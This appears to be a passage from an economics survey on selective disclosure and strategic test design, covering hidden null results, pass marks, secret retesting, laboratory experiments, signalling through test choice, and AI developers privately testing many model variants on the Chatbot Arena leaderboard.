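The firm will pay for this testing even though it gains nothing from it on average. Suppose it has only the reliable test from the two-test example, and running it costs money. If buyers expect the firm to test, it gets an average price of 0.5 by testing and only 1/6 by not testing, so it is willing to spend up to 1/3. If buyers could always see whether it had tested, it would spend nothing, because they would pay 0.5 for a product they knew was untested.

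If the test costs more than 0.2, there is a second equilibrium in which the firm doesn't test and buyers pay 0.5 when it discloses nothing. Testing in secret would raise the firm's average price to 0.7, a gain of only 0.2, which is less than the test costs.

Testing costs may also differ between firms. In an example from DeMarzo and colleagues, the average cost is a fifth of the value of a good product, and 47% of firms choose to test. Firms that test receive an average price of 0.57 before costs, compared with 0.44 for those that don't. Firms that can test cheaply thus profit at the expense of firms that can't.

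### Why the pass mark is too low

Under the minimum principle, the firm prefers tests that give results more often and tests that are more accurate. But it may have to choose between the two, and its choice won't always be best for buyers. Suppose it can use either a perfect test that gives no result 50% of the time or a cruder test that gives no result 20% of the time. When the cruder test gives a result, it passes 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones. Silence is worth 0.30 with the cruder test and 0.33 with the perfect one, so the firm chooses the cruder test. Buyers would have learned more from the perfect test, because the average squared gap between price and true quality is 0.17 with that test and 0.19 with the cruder one.

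The firm also gains nothing from detail about results it would show anyway. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that if a test reports every good result as a simple "pass", the value of silence stays the same. So the firm prefers a pass/fail test if it is even slightly cheaper or more reliable than a detailed one.

The firm sets its pass mark too low. Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and the test gives no result 25% of the time. Passing a product raises the firm's average price if the product is worth more than the price of silence and lowers it if the product is worth less, so the firm sets the pass mark at the price of silence, which here is 33. Products that pass sell for their average value of 67, even one worth only 34, which should have sold for about the same as a silent product.

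Prices would be more accurate if the test failed products that now barely pass. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the most informative pass mark is halfway between the price of a pass and the price of silence, which is 58 in this example. A firm wouldn't choose this mark on its own, but if a regulator made it the minimum, the firm would adopt it and go no higher.

The table gives the results for three levels of reliability. Its measure of how informative prices are is the share of the variation in quality that prices reflect. This share is 0% if every product sells for the same price and 100% if every product sells for exactly what it is worth.

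| How often the test gives no result | Pass mark the firm chooses | Variation reflected in prices | Best minimum pass mark | Variation reflected with that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 33% | 58 | 46% |
| 4% | 17 | 33% | 52 | 69% |
| 1% | 9 | 22% | 50 | 74% |

Without a minimum standard, buyers gain nothing when the rate of null results falls from 25% to 4%, and they lose when it falls further to 1%. A more reliable test makes silence look worse, so the firm lowers the pass mark to avoid having to stay silent, until almost everything passes. DeMarzo and colleagues note that, in the limit, a pass might give buyers no information. With a minimum standard, the same improvements in reliability make prices much more informative.

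A minimum standard can also save money. When testing is costly, a somewhat higher pass mark makes silence less damaging to a firm, so fewer firms pay for a test. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a small enough increase still leaves buyers better informed overall. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher pass mark than firms would choose, but its fees discourage some firms from testing.

### When outsiders can see which test the firm chose

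The pass mark in the table falls as the test becomes more reliable. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that it would rise instead if outsiders could always see which test the firm had chosen.

In Shishkin's model, a firm wants a regulator to accept its product but doesn't know how demanding the regulator is. It knows only that the regulator's standard is most likely to be near some level above the product's expected quality. The firm can design any test, but there is a fixed chance that the test will produce no evidence, and the firm can hide any evidence it gets. Shishkin compares overt testing with a version of covert testing in which the regulator sees the design only if the firm shows a result.

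If the test is unreliable, the firm chooses a pass/fail test in both versions. If the test is reliable enough, the firm chooses one with a fail, a pass and exact scores in between, and it makes no difference whether the regulator can see this choice. When the firm uses a pass/fail test, the pass mark is always higher in the covert version than in the overt one. Greater reliability narrows this gap by lowering the covert mark and raising the overt one.

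With overt testing, a firm that often gets no evidence makes up for this by setting a low pass mark, so that most of the evidence it does get is good enough to show. It raises the pass mark as the test becomes more reliable. With covert testing, the regulator can't respond to a change in the test unless the firm shows a result, so the firm takes the regulator's view of silence as given. Silence does little harm when null results are common, so the firm can set a harder test, which is more impressive to pass. As null results become rarer, silence becomes more damaging, and the firm sets an easier test to avoid it.

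So an outsider who hears that a testing method has become more reliable can't conclude that a pass now means more, and it may mean less if the firm chooses its pass mark in secret. This doesn't imply that regulators should always want to see the test. In a related model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) find that the receiver always prefers covert testing.

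### Secrecy can distort the product as well as the test

A firm that can hide bad results has a reason to gamble. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) studies a firm that secretly chooses what to develop and may later be able to prove how it turned out. In the paper's example, one project is certain to be worth 4, and the other is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, for an average of 3. The firm cares only about what outsiders think its project is worth.

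If outsiders expect the safe project, they value a silent firm at 4. A firm that secretly takes the risky project instead can reveal that it is worth 6 when it has proof, and otherwise stay silent and still be valued at 4, so it always gains by switching. If the chance of having proof is no more than one half, the firm takes the risky project in the only equilibrium. Outsiders expect this, so the firm's average payoff is 3 instead of 4, and it would be better off if it had no control over what outsiders learned.

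Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that such a firm gets at least half of what the best project would have earned it, and in some cases barely more than half. DeMarzo and colleagues' model is the special case in which every option has the same average value, so a hidden choice can affect what buyers learn but not what the product is worth.

A rival who wants outsiders to think badly of the project, and who may have proof of how it turned out, can correct the bias or reverse it. If the rival and the firm are equally likely to have proof, the firm chooses the best project. If the rival is more likely to have it, the firm becomes too cautious, because the rival can choose which results to reveal.

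### Whether people are sceptical enough of silence

These results all assume that outsiders correctly work out what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants at random and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal the number to the receiver or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones.

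This is the game with five grades from the start of the section, so in theory senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever a sender says nothing. In practice, senders revealed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s about 80% of the time, but hid about half of the 2s. Some participants kept the same role throughout, while others switched roles at random. One group learned the true number after every round.

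| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s that senders revealed | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Receivers understood that silence was bad news, since they guessed well below the overall average of 3. But they didn't realise how bad it was, and senders took advantage. In the group with fixed roles, senders expected receivers to guess 2.27 on average after silence, which was almost exactly right, so it made sense to hide a 2. Participants who played both roles were still too trusting as receivers, even though they were shrewd as senders.

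Receivers learned to guess accurately when they saw the true number after every round. But when Jin and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten, receivers still lost about 9% of what they could have earned, which wasn't statistically different from the 10.5% they lost at the original stakes. Showing participants how often senders in their session had revealed each number didn't improve their guesses either.

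Outside the laboratory, buyers rarely get such quick feedback. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that when film studios kept their weaker films from critics until release, audiences didn't fully infer that these films tended to be worse. Many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it, although other explanations, such as customers' lack of interest, are harder to rule out in that case.

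Every sender in the experiment had a number to reveal, and every receiver knew it. When a test may produce no result, outsiders have a harder task because they must also judge how often this happens. The experiment doesn't show whether they would then be too trusting or too suspicious of firms that have nothing to show.

If buyers are too trusting, some of the theory's predictions still hold. Suppose buyers in the two-test example treat silence as no news and pay 0.5 when the firm is silent. The firm's average price is then 0.7 with the more reliable test and 0.625 with the other, so it still prefers the more reliable one. But hiding bad results now brings it a lasting profit, whereas with sceptical buyers its average price was 0.5 whatever it hid.

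Trusting buyers can lead the firm to set a harder test. In the first row of the pass-mark table, the mark would rise from 33 to 50, because the firm could get 50 for a product worth less than that by failing it and staying silent. Buyers would learn more from a pass, but they would pay 50 for products the firm stayed silent about, which are worth 35 on average. Overall, prices would be slightly less accurate than with sceptical buyers.

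Buyers' trust also gives the firm less reason to test at all. In the two-test example, sceptical buyers paid 1/6 when the firm was silent, and the firm was willing to spend up to 1/3 on the reliable test to avoid that price. If buyers pay 0.5 when the firm is silent, the test raises the firm's average price by only 0.2, so the firm will spend at most 0.2 on it.

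## Running extra tests in secret and showing the best one

A firm whose tests always give a result can still leave outsiders uncertain if it can test again. Suppose its results are hard evidence, and anyone who sees a result also sees the design of the test that produced it. The only thing outsiders don't know is how many other tests the firm ran.

In the approval example, the firm's best public test passes every safe product and one third of the unsafe ones, so a product that passes is safe with probability 3/4, exactly what the regulator requires. Suppose the firm can repeat this test in secret. After each test it has a 50% chance of being able to run another, so on average it can run two. Because it can retest unsafe products that fail, the firm can eventually show a pass for half of all unsafe products. The probability that a product with a pass is safe is then only 2/3. A regulator who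 assumed that each product was tested only once would approve those with a pass, and would lose 0.25 per product on average.

### How a stricter test makes up for the repeats

Arieli and Stewart show that the firm can solve this problem by using a harder test. In their model, the firm privately learns how many tests it can run, designs them, sees the results and shows the regulator as many results as it likes. The regulator doesn't know how many tests the firm can run, only how likely each number is.

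With the odds above, the firm should use a test that passes every safe product and 20% of the unsafe ones. If it has 600 products, half of them safe, all 300 safe products pass at the first attempt. Of the 300 unsafe ones, 60 pass at the first attempt, 24 at the second, about 10 at the third and so on, or 100 in total. Someone who assumed that the firm had run only one test would put the probability of safety after a pass at 300/360, or 5/6. The regulator allows for repeated tests, so it puts the probability at 300/400, or 3/4, and approves. The firm wins approval for 400 of the 600 products, which gives it its full-commitment payoff of 2/3, even though the regulator never learns how many tests the firm ran.

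The more often the firm can repeat the test, the stricter each test has to be. The table uses Arieli and Stewart's formula, in which the chance of a further test is the same after every test.

| Average number of tests the firm can run | Unsafe products that pass a single test | Probability of safety at face value | Probability of safety after allowing for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 75% |
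| 2 | 20% | 83% | 75% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 75% |

Other odds need a different test, but one always exists. If a single test passes nearly every unsafe product, nearly all of them will end up with a pass, and if it passes almost none, few will, so some test in between lets exactly one third through in the end.

Firms that can run extra tests gain at the expense of those that can't. In the two-test case, a firm that can run only one test wins approval 60% of the time, while the others win it 73% of the time on average. The regulator gains 0.2 per product from the one-test firms and loses 0.2 per product from the rest, but it can't tell the two groups apart.

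Arieli and Stewart's general theorem requires that the firm can always run at least one test and that the regulator has a "punishing action", meaning a response that makes sense under some belief about the product and that the firm never prefers to any outcome of its best public test. In the approval example, the punishing action is rejection. The regulator rejects every product unless the firm shows a pass on the expected test, so the firm gains nothing by switching to a laxer one. A punishing action always exists if the firm wants the same thing whether or not the product is safe.

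The first condition matters more than it may seem. Suppose 10% of firms can't test. The regulator can't approve silent firms, because every firm with a failed product would then stay silent too. So it rejects the untested products, half of which are safe, and the firm's expected payoff falls from 2/3 to 0.6. Arieli and Stewart prove that a firm with the same goal in every state avoids this loss only if its best public test would give it its worst outcome even for the best products, with a chance at least as high as the chance that the firm can't test. In the approval example, that chance is zero because safe products always pass.

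### When one more test is tempting

Dai and colleagues find that hidden tests can reduce the firm's payoff even when it can always run at least one test. In their model, the firm runs one test in public and may then be able to run more in secret. Their main example has three outcomes, which we again call rejection (worth 0 to the firm), a limited release (worth 2) and a full release (worth 3). The regulator allows a limited release once the probability that the product is good reaches 1/3, and a full release once it reaches 2/3.

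Suppose the public test leaves the regulator's belief that the product is good at 1/2, so the firm gets a limited release. If the firm can run one more test, it will secretly run one that shows for certain whether the product is good. It will reveal a good result to get a full release, but hide a bad one and keep the limited release. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the firm could not do better by proving any of the states that the belief leaves open. In this example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible. A belief of 3/4 is credible because the firm already has a full release, and a belief of 0 is credible because the product is known to be bad, so the firm has no good news to prove.

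Suppose there are 400 products, 100 of them good. The best public test passes all the good ones and 200 of the bad ones, so a product that passes has a 1/3 chance of being good. The firm gets a limited release for 300 of the 400 products, and its average payoff is 1.5. Now suppose half of all firms can run an extra test, and they use it to prove that 50 of the good products are good. That leaves 250 products with a pass and no proof, of which only 50 are good. The regulator now gives each of these a 1/5 chance of being good, so it rejects them all.

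The firm can recover some of the loss by changing its tests. Its best possible payoff is 1.31 under Dai and colleagues' formula for this kind of example, compared with 1.5 under full commitment and 0.75 if it always revealed the truth. The payoff is lowest, at 1.25, when one third of firms can't run an extra test. If the regulator knows whether the firm can run one, the payoff returns to 1.5.

Dai and colleagues prove a general rule for settings like this one, where better news moves the regulator towards outcomes the firm prefers. The firm can reach its full-commitment payoff whatever the odds of extra tests if and only if its best public test produces only credible beliefs. The approval example meets this condition because a fail proves the product unsafe and a pass already wins approval. If the condition does not hold, a little uncertainty about the number of tests may do no harm, and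 the firm still gets close to its full payoff when one number is nearly certain. The firm is sure to get less than its full payoff when the regulator thinks many numbers are possible.

### Whether a regulator may disbelieve proof

Arieli and Stewart's main theorem also covers an example with three outcomes and would give the firm the full 1.5. The disagreement comes from what the regulator may believe when a firm shows it something unexpected. Arieli and Stewart's main model puts no limit on these beliefs, so if a firm shows unexpected proof that its product is good, the regulator may conclude that the product is bad and reject it. Firms foresee this, so they never look for the proof. Dai and colleagues rule out such beliefs by requiring the regulator to give zero probability to a product being bad when the evidence shows that it can't be.

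Arieli and Stewart's requirement that beliefs respect the evidence is hard to dispute when the evidence is conclusive, since nothing the firm might be hiding could overturn it. Extreme suspicion is easier to defend when the evidence is merely strong, because a firm with one impressive result may have hidden several bad ones. Arieli and Stewart point out that if no test could rule out any state, this requirement would make no difference to their result. Safety tests seldom prove anything for certain, so this case is realistic. Still, it is hard to imagine a real regulator rejecting a product because the evidence for it was better than expected.

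In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, Arieli and Stewart also consider regulators who must respect the evidence. The firm then gets its full payoff if the regulator has a suitable punishment for every set of states that the evidence might leave open. For a firm with the same goal in every state, this condition amounts to Dai and colleagues' requirement that beliefs be credible. In the approval example, the firm can therefore get 2/3 under either approach.

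### When the regulator knows how many tests were possible

These difficulties disappear if the regulator knows how many tests the firm could have run. Suppose a laboratory offers each firm exactly three extra slots. The firm can run its best test in public, fill the three slots with tests that reveal nothing, and show all four results. The regulator then knows the firm is hiding nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that such a firm gets its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. A log or register that fixed the number of tests could have the same effect.

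This helps the firm more than the regulator, whose payoff from the best public test in the approval example is 0. The regulator can even benefit from uncertainty. Dai and colleagues show that if the regulator can't put any upper limit on the number of extra tests, there is also an equilibrium in which it treats anything short of proof as a sign of hidden failures. The firm then reveals the truth in its public test. In the approval example, the firm and the regulator would each get a payoff of 1/2.

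A regulator often can't work out how many tests a firm ran, even if it knows the firm's plans. Felgenhauer and Xu (2021), in *The face value of arguments with and without manipulation*, explain that this depends on when the firm decides how many to run. If the firm chooses the number in advance, the regulator may be able to deduce it and treat any missing result as bad news. But if the firm decides after each result whether to continue, a pass could have come from the first test or the fifth.

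### When each test costs money

So far the firm has used every available test. If tests are costly, the firm may stop after a failure because another test isn't worth the money.

Suppose each test in the approval example costs 0.1, and the firm can run as many as it likes. A fail proves that the product is unsafe, so testing again is worthwhile only if an unsafe product has more than a 10% chance of passing. With the test that passes one third of unsafe products, the firm would keep testing until it got a pass. Every product would eventually pass, so a pass would give the regulator no information. But if the regulator accepts only a test that passes one in ten unsafe products, the firm would gain nothing on average by testing again after a fail, so it can stop. A pass then means a 91% chance that the product is safe. The firm's expected payoff is 0.45 after costs, and the regulator's is 0.35.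 If the test were public, the firm would use the one that passes a third of unsafe products and get 0.57, and the regulator would get 0.

Cheaper tests make the standard stricter. If a test costs 0.01, it has to fail 99 out of 100 unsafe products to stop the firm from trying again, so a product that passes has a 99% chance of being safe. The regulator can insist on the stricter test because a pass on a laxer one suggests that the firm kept testing until the product passed by chance.

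Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) analysed costly private testing when the firm can design each test. Felgenhauer (2017) reports in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* that the firm in their model runs only one test in the equilibrium it likes best. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) had earlier studied tests of fixed quality. They asked how many favourable results a firm would have to show, since a regulator can't ask for a stricter test in that case.

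Felgenhauer's own model makes the regulator pay a small cost to check a test's design. Public testing then fails completely. The firm's best public test leaves the regulator no better off, so the regulator won't pay to check it, and a firm that expects no check runs a worthless test. With private testing, the regulator's suspicion of hidden failures can force the firm to use a test good enough to be worth checking.

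A strict standard may backfire if the firm can forge results at a cost. Felgenhauer and Xu show that a higher standard makes it harder to pass honestly, which can lead the firm to forge a pass or give up. They conclude that standards should be no higher for methods that are easy to fake than for methods that aren't, and they warn that stricter statistical thresholds in science could lead to more fabricated findings.

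Lou (2023) considers a different remedy. As Dai and colleagues describe the model, a firm that shows one result must also show the results of every earlier test. In the approval example, this would stop a firm from failing twice and showing only the pass that followed. It wouldn't remove the temptation in the three-outcome example, because the firm could still run another test after its public one and hide a bad result. The rule also needs some way to establish the order of the tests.

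### Selected evidence in the laboratory

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested how people deal with selected evidence. They recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University and made each one a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer chose a red or yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these percentages were reversed.

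The sender saw the colour of the urn and all the balls drawn, and could show the receiver some of them but couldn't change the letters on them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the receiver's guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. In some sessions senders could show one ball, and in others up to three. The computer drew either as many balls as the sender could show, or 10, or 50, and receivers always knew how many it had drawn.

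If the computer drew only one ball and it was an A, the urn is red with probability 0.82. An A chosen as the best of 50 draws is almost no evidence, because even a yellow urn gives at least one A 99.5% of the time. Receivers' average guess after a single A was 0.82 when the computer drew one ball and 0.64 when it drew 50. They allowed for senders choosing what to show, but not enough. In the one-ball sessions with 50 draws, their guesses were about 10 percentage points too high on average, given what senders actually did.

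The table shows how informative the messages were in the last 15 rounds, measured by the correlation between the colour of the urn and a receiver's guess. The predicted column assumes that senders always show their best balls. The next column gives the correlation for a perfectly rational receiver facing the students' actual messages, and the last column gives it for the real receivers.

| Balls the sender could show | Balls drawn | Predicted | Rational receiver | Real receivers |
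|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Having more evidence to choose from can make a message more informative or less. A sender who can show three balls out of 10 will have three As to show about 90% of the time if the urn is red, but only 7% of the time if it is yellow. If the sender can choose from 50 balls, they will have three As 89% of the time even if the urn is yellow. So the best three of 10 reveal more about the urn than three balls drawn at random, while the best three of 50 reveal little.

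Messages in the 50-ball sessions were more informative than predicted, mainly because some senders seemed reluctant to mislead. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow. They made up 17% of senders in the sessions where senders drew 50 balls and showed three, and they earned about a fifth less than those who always showed their best balls. A company with a product to sell may not show the same restraint.

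In the sessions with 10 or 50 balls, requiring senders to show something would have made little difference because they almost always did. When the computer drew only as many balls as the sender could show, senders withheld about a third of them. Receivers misread silence and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection did more harm overall because it was far more common.

Farina and colleagues made sure receivers in this experiment knew exactly how many balls the sender had to choose from, so that mistakes would reflect poor reasoning about selection rather than wrong guesses about the number. A regulator who doesn't know how many tests a firm ran could make both kinds of mistake.

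### Private entries on a public leaderboard

AI developers have been able to choose their best result on a well-known public ranking. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models and scores the models from users' votes on which is better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers entered many unreleased variants of a model under other names, saw the scores privately and published only the best. By their count, Meta entered 27 such variants between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google entered 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on Chatbot Arena.

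How much a developer gains from this depends on how widely the variants' scores differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Singh and colleagues' paper reports inconsistent gains from its simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in.

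LMArena's estimate concerns luck in the votes. Singh and colleagues measured this luck on the real leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from that noise. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If they are standard 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would initially score about 20 points too high.

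Variants can also differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This benefits users if the developer then releases that model. But according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Llama 4 model that Meta listed on the leaderboard was customized to appeal to voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

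The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena, now called Arena, said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test privately. By late May 2025, LMArena had counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

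Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private entries, such as three at a time per developer. With both rules in place, readers could see every result a developer had to choose from.

The operator has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April 2026, a score based on votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that previews a model publicly on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also can't stop a test of a public model once it has begun, so a developer can't respond to poor early results by withdrawing the model.

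These rules deal with lucky votes and some model substitutions, but they don't reveal how many variants a developer tried. Developers may still test as many unreleased variants as the system can handle, receive the results privately and withdraw any variant. Arena also has a growing commercial interest in testing. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

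## What a firm's choice of a visible test reveals

A developer that has tried many variants in private knows a good deal about its model before it enters a public test, and a drug company that has finished its animal studies knows a good deal about its drug. Outsiders can't see this earlier work. But if they can see which test the firm chooses next, they may learn something about the earlier results, because a firm with poor ones has reason to avoid a hard test.

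A firm's choice of a visible test is a case of signalling. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, call an equilibrium separating if each kind of firm makes a different choice, which reveals its kind, and pooling if every kind makes the same choice, which reveals nothing. Separation requires that a firm with poor private results gain nothing by copying a firm with good ones.

### When a weak firm would not copy a hard test

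Suppose each firm in the approval example, where the regulator requires a 3/4 probability that a product is safe, now has some private evidence. Half the firms are strong, with a 70% chance that their product is safe, and half are weak, with a 30% chance. The regulator can't tell them apart and wouldn't approve either kind without a test. Approval is worth 10 to the firm, and any test costs 6.5. Every test passes all safe products, and the firm publicly chooses what share of unsafe products the test also passes.

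If the regulator knew which firms were strong, a strong firm could use a test that passed 78% of unsafe products. A product that passed would then have exactly a 75% chance of being safe, and the firm would earn 2.8 on average after paying for the test. A weak firm would earn nothing, because a test strict enough to make up for its poor prospects would win it approval only 40% of the time, too rarely to cover the cost of the test.

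When the regulator can't tell firms apart, a weak firm would copy the lax test, pass 84% of the time and earn 1.9. The strong firm can prevent this by choosing a test that passes only half of unsafe products. A weak firm would pass that test 65% of the time, so its expected gain from approval would be 6.5, which is what the test costs. It would gain nothing by copying and can stay out. The strong firm pays the same for the test but passes 85% of the time, so it earns 2.

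A product that passes now has an 82% chance of being safe, more than the regulator requires. With the payoffs from the approval example, the regulator gains 0.25 on average from each strong firm. It would gain nothing if it knew which firms were strong, because those firms would then use the laxer test. Hedlund (2014), in *Bayesian signaling*, points out that a firm may therefore want to reveal its private information before testing, even though the other side would rather not hear it.

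This result depends on the test being expensive. If it cost only 1, a weak firm would take a strict test even if the regulator knew the firm was weak. With a test that passes one in seven unsafe products, the firm would win approval 40% of the time and earn 3. A strong firm could deter copying only with a test at least that strict, and it would earn no more that way than by taking the same test as the weak firm. So both kinds of firm choose the same test, which might pass between one in seven and one in three unsafe products, and the regulator learns only from whether the product passes.

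### How the regulator should read an unexpected choice

Even with the expensive test, the strong firm might have to be stricter than this. Suppose the regulator expects strong firms to use a test that passes one in seven unsafe products and assumes that any firm using a laxer one is weak. Strong firms then have to use the strict test and earn only 0.9. This is an equilibrium because no firm uses a laxer test, so nothing contradicts the regulator's assumption.

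Economists use rules called refinements to exclude equilibria that rest on implausible suspicions. One of the most common is D1, from a family of rules that began with *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987). When a firm makes an unexpected choice, the regulator considers which of its own possible beliefs would make that choice profitable for each kind of firm. If one kind would profit under a wider range of beliefs than another, the regulator shouldn't attribute the choice to the other kind.

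Suppose a firm unexpectedly uses a test that passes 40% of unsafe products. A strong firm would earn 1.7 if the regulator recognized it as strong. A weak firm would lose 0.7 even if the regulator mistook it for strong. Under D1 the regulator must therefore conclude that the firm is strong, so it approves the product after a pass. The same reasoning applies to any test that passes fewer than half of unsafe products, so strong firms can relax their test until it passes half. Weak firms would also profit from a test that passes more than half, so D1 no longer requires the regulator to conclude that a firm using such a test is strong.

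D1 assumes that the regulator considers what each kind of firm would have earned by doing what was expected. Kreps and Sobel note a common criticism of such rules, that the payoffs from a doubtful equilibrium are a poor baseline for judging departures from it.

### When good news costs more than bad news

In the example, a test cost the same whatever it found. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, studies a firm whose testing costs depend on the results. The firm gathers small pieces of evidence one at a time and stops when either the good or the bad pieces are ahead by a margin set in advance. Wider margins make the test more rigorous and more expensive.

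Bad news costs more than good news in a drug trial if the company has to give existing drugs to patients who don't recover. Good news costs more for a start-up that pays its engineers a bonus for every feature that works in a prototype.

Jiang proves that if good news is at most somewhat more expensive than bad, only one equilibrium satisfies D1, and in it the firms that test reveal their private information through their choice of test. The weakest firm chooses the test it would choose if the regulator knew its private information. Each stronger firm chooses the test it likes best among those that the firm just below it wouldn't copy. All but the weakest therefore test more rigorously than they would if the regulator had their information. If testing is so expensive that the weakest firms can't profit from it, they don't test.

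The extra rigour takes a different form in Jiang's model than in the example. A pass still only just convinces the regulator, but a fail becomes stronger evidence that the product is bad. The regulator learns more, but its payoff rises only if it has committed to a higher standard than it would otherwise apply.

If good news is much costlier than bad, the strong firm can lose its advantage, because it expects more good news and so expects to pay more for the same test. Rigorous tests are then most expensive for the firms that would use them to prove their confidence, and several kinds of firm may choose the same test. When all of them can choose the same test in an equilibrium that satisfies D1, at least one such equilibrium has a less rigorous test than the firm would have chosen with no private information.

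So a regulator that can hold firms to a stricter standard has reason to welcome their private knowledge when bad news is costlier than good news. When good news is much costlier, the regulator may do better to make firms reveal what they know, or choose a test before they know anything.

### When a firm that knows it is bad has nothing to lose

In *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2014), the firm knows for certain whether its product is good before it chooses a test, and tests are free. The regulator would reject a product if the firm's choice of test revealed that it was bad, so a firm with a bad product always wants to copy the choice of a firm with a good one. Perez-Richet shows that we can therefore treat every equilibrium as a pooling equilibrium, in which both kinds of firm choose the same test.

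The good firm's preferences still affect which test good and bad firms share. A good firm is sure to pass a perfect test, so if one is available, it won't accept a test it might fail. In the approval example, the shared test must therefore pass every safe product. It may also pass anything from none to a third of the unsafe ones, and theory alone doesn't determine the fraction.

When no perfect test is available, many more outcomes are possible, and Perez-Richet argues for the one that good firms like best. A small change in the rules can then have a large effect. Suppose 80% of products are safe, so the regulator would approve them untested, and firms must choose a test that is between 55% and 95% accurate. A product that fails a 55% test still has a 77% chance of being safe, so the regulator approves it anyway, and a good firm is happy with that test. If the minimum accuracy rises to 60%,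 the regulator rejects products that fail. A good firm now wants the smallest chance of failing by mistake, so it chooses the 95% test.

Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, also find pooling. In their model, a firm knows its product's quality and chooses a tougher or softer reviewer to judge it publicly before launch. A firm with a bad product can invite the same reviewer just as easily as a firm with a good one, so the invitation is no evidence of quality, although a good review is. The firm always picks either the toughest or the softest reviewer available. It picks the toughest if customers start out doubtful and have little information of their own.

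Hedlund gets almost the opposite result with free tests. In that model, the firm has only partial information, and its payoff rises smoothly as outsiders think better of the product. If unreasonable suspicions are excluded, either the firm's choice of test reveals its private information or the test reveals the truth about the product. A sufficiently rigorous test can deter a weak firm in this model, because outsiders who know the firm is weak still value its product more than one that has failed a perfect test.

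### Whether the firm gains by knowing more

*On the Value of Persuasion by Experts* (Alonso and Câmara, 2017) shows that a firm can't benefit, on average, from looking privately before it chooses a public test, if tests are free and the firm has access to a perfect one that it can make as vague as it likes. Under these conditions, an uninformed firm could design a single test that gives outsiders the same information as the informed firm's choice of test and the result combined.

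Private knowledge can help when the available tests are limited. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a prosecutor knows that a defendant has a secret account in country A or country B, but not which. The money is equally likely to be legal or corrupt, and the judge convicts only if certain of guilt. The prosecutor can investigate the banks of only one country. Guessing which one leads to a conviction 25% of the time. A private tip about the country raises this to 50%, because the prosecutor then investigates the right one.

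Their other example shows both effects. A phone retailer can let customers test how well each phone suits them, and it can hire an expert salesperson who quickly sees which brand a customer needs. If the retailer has only limited tests, the expert raises its average profit per customer from 5 to 7.4. If it has a perfect test that it can blur, the expert lowers its profit from 7.5 to 7.4.

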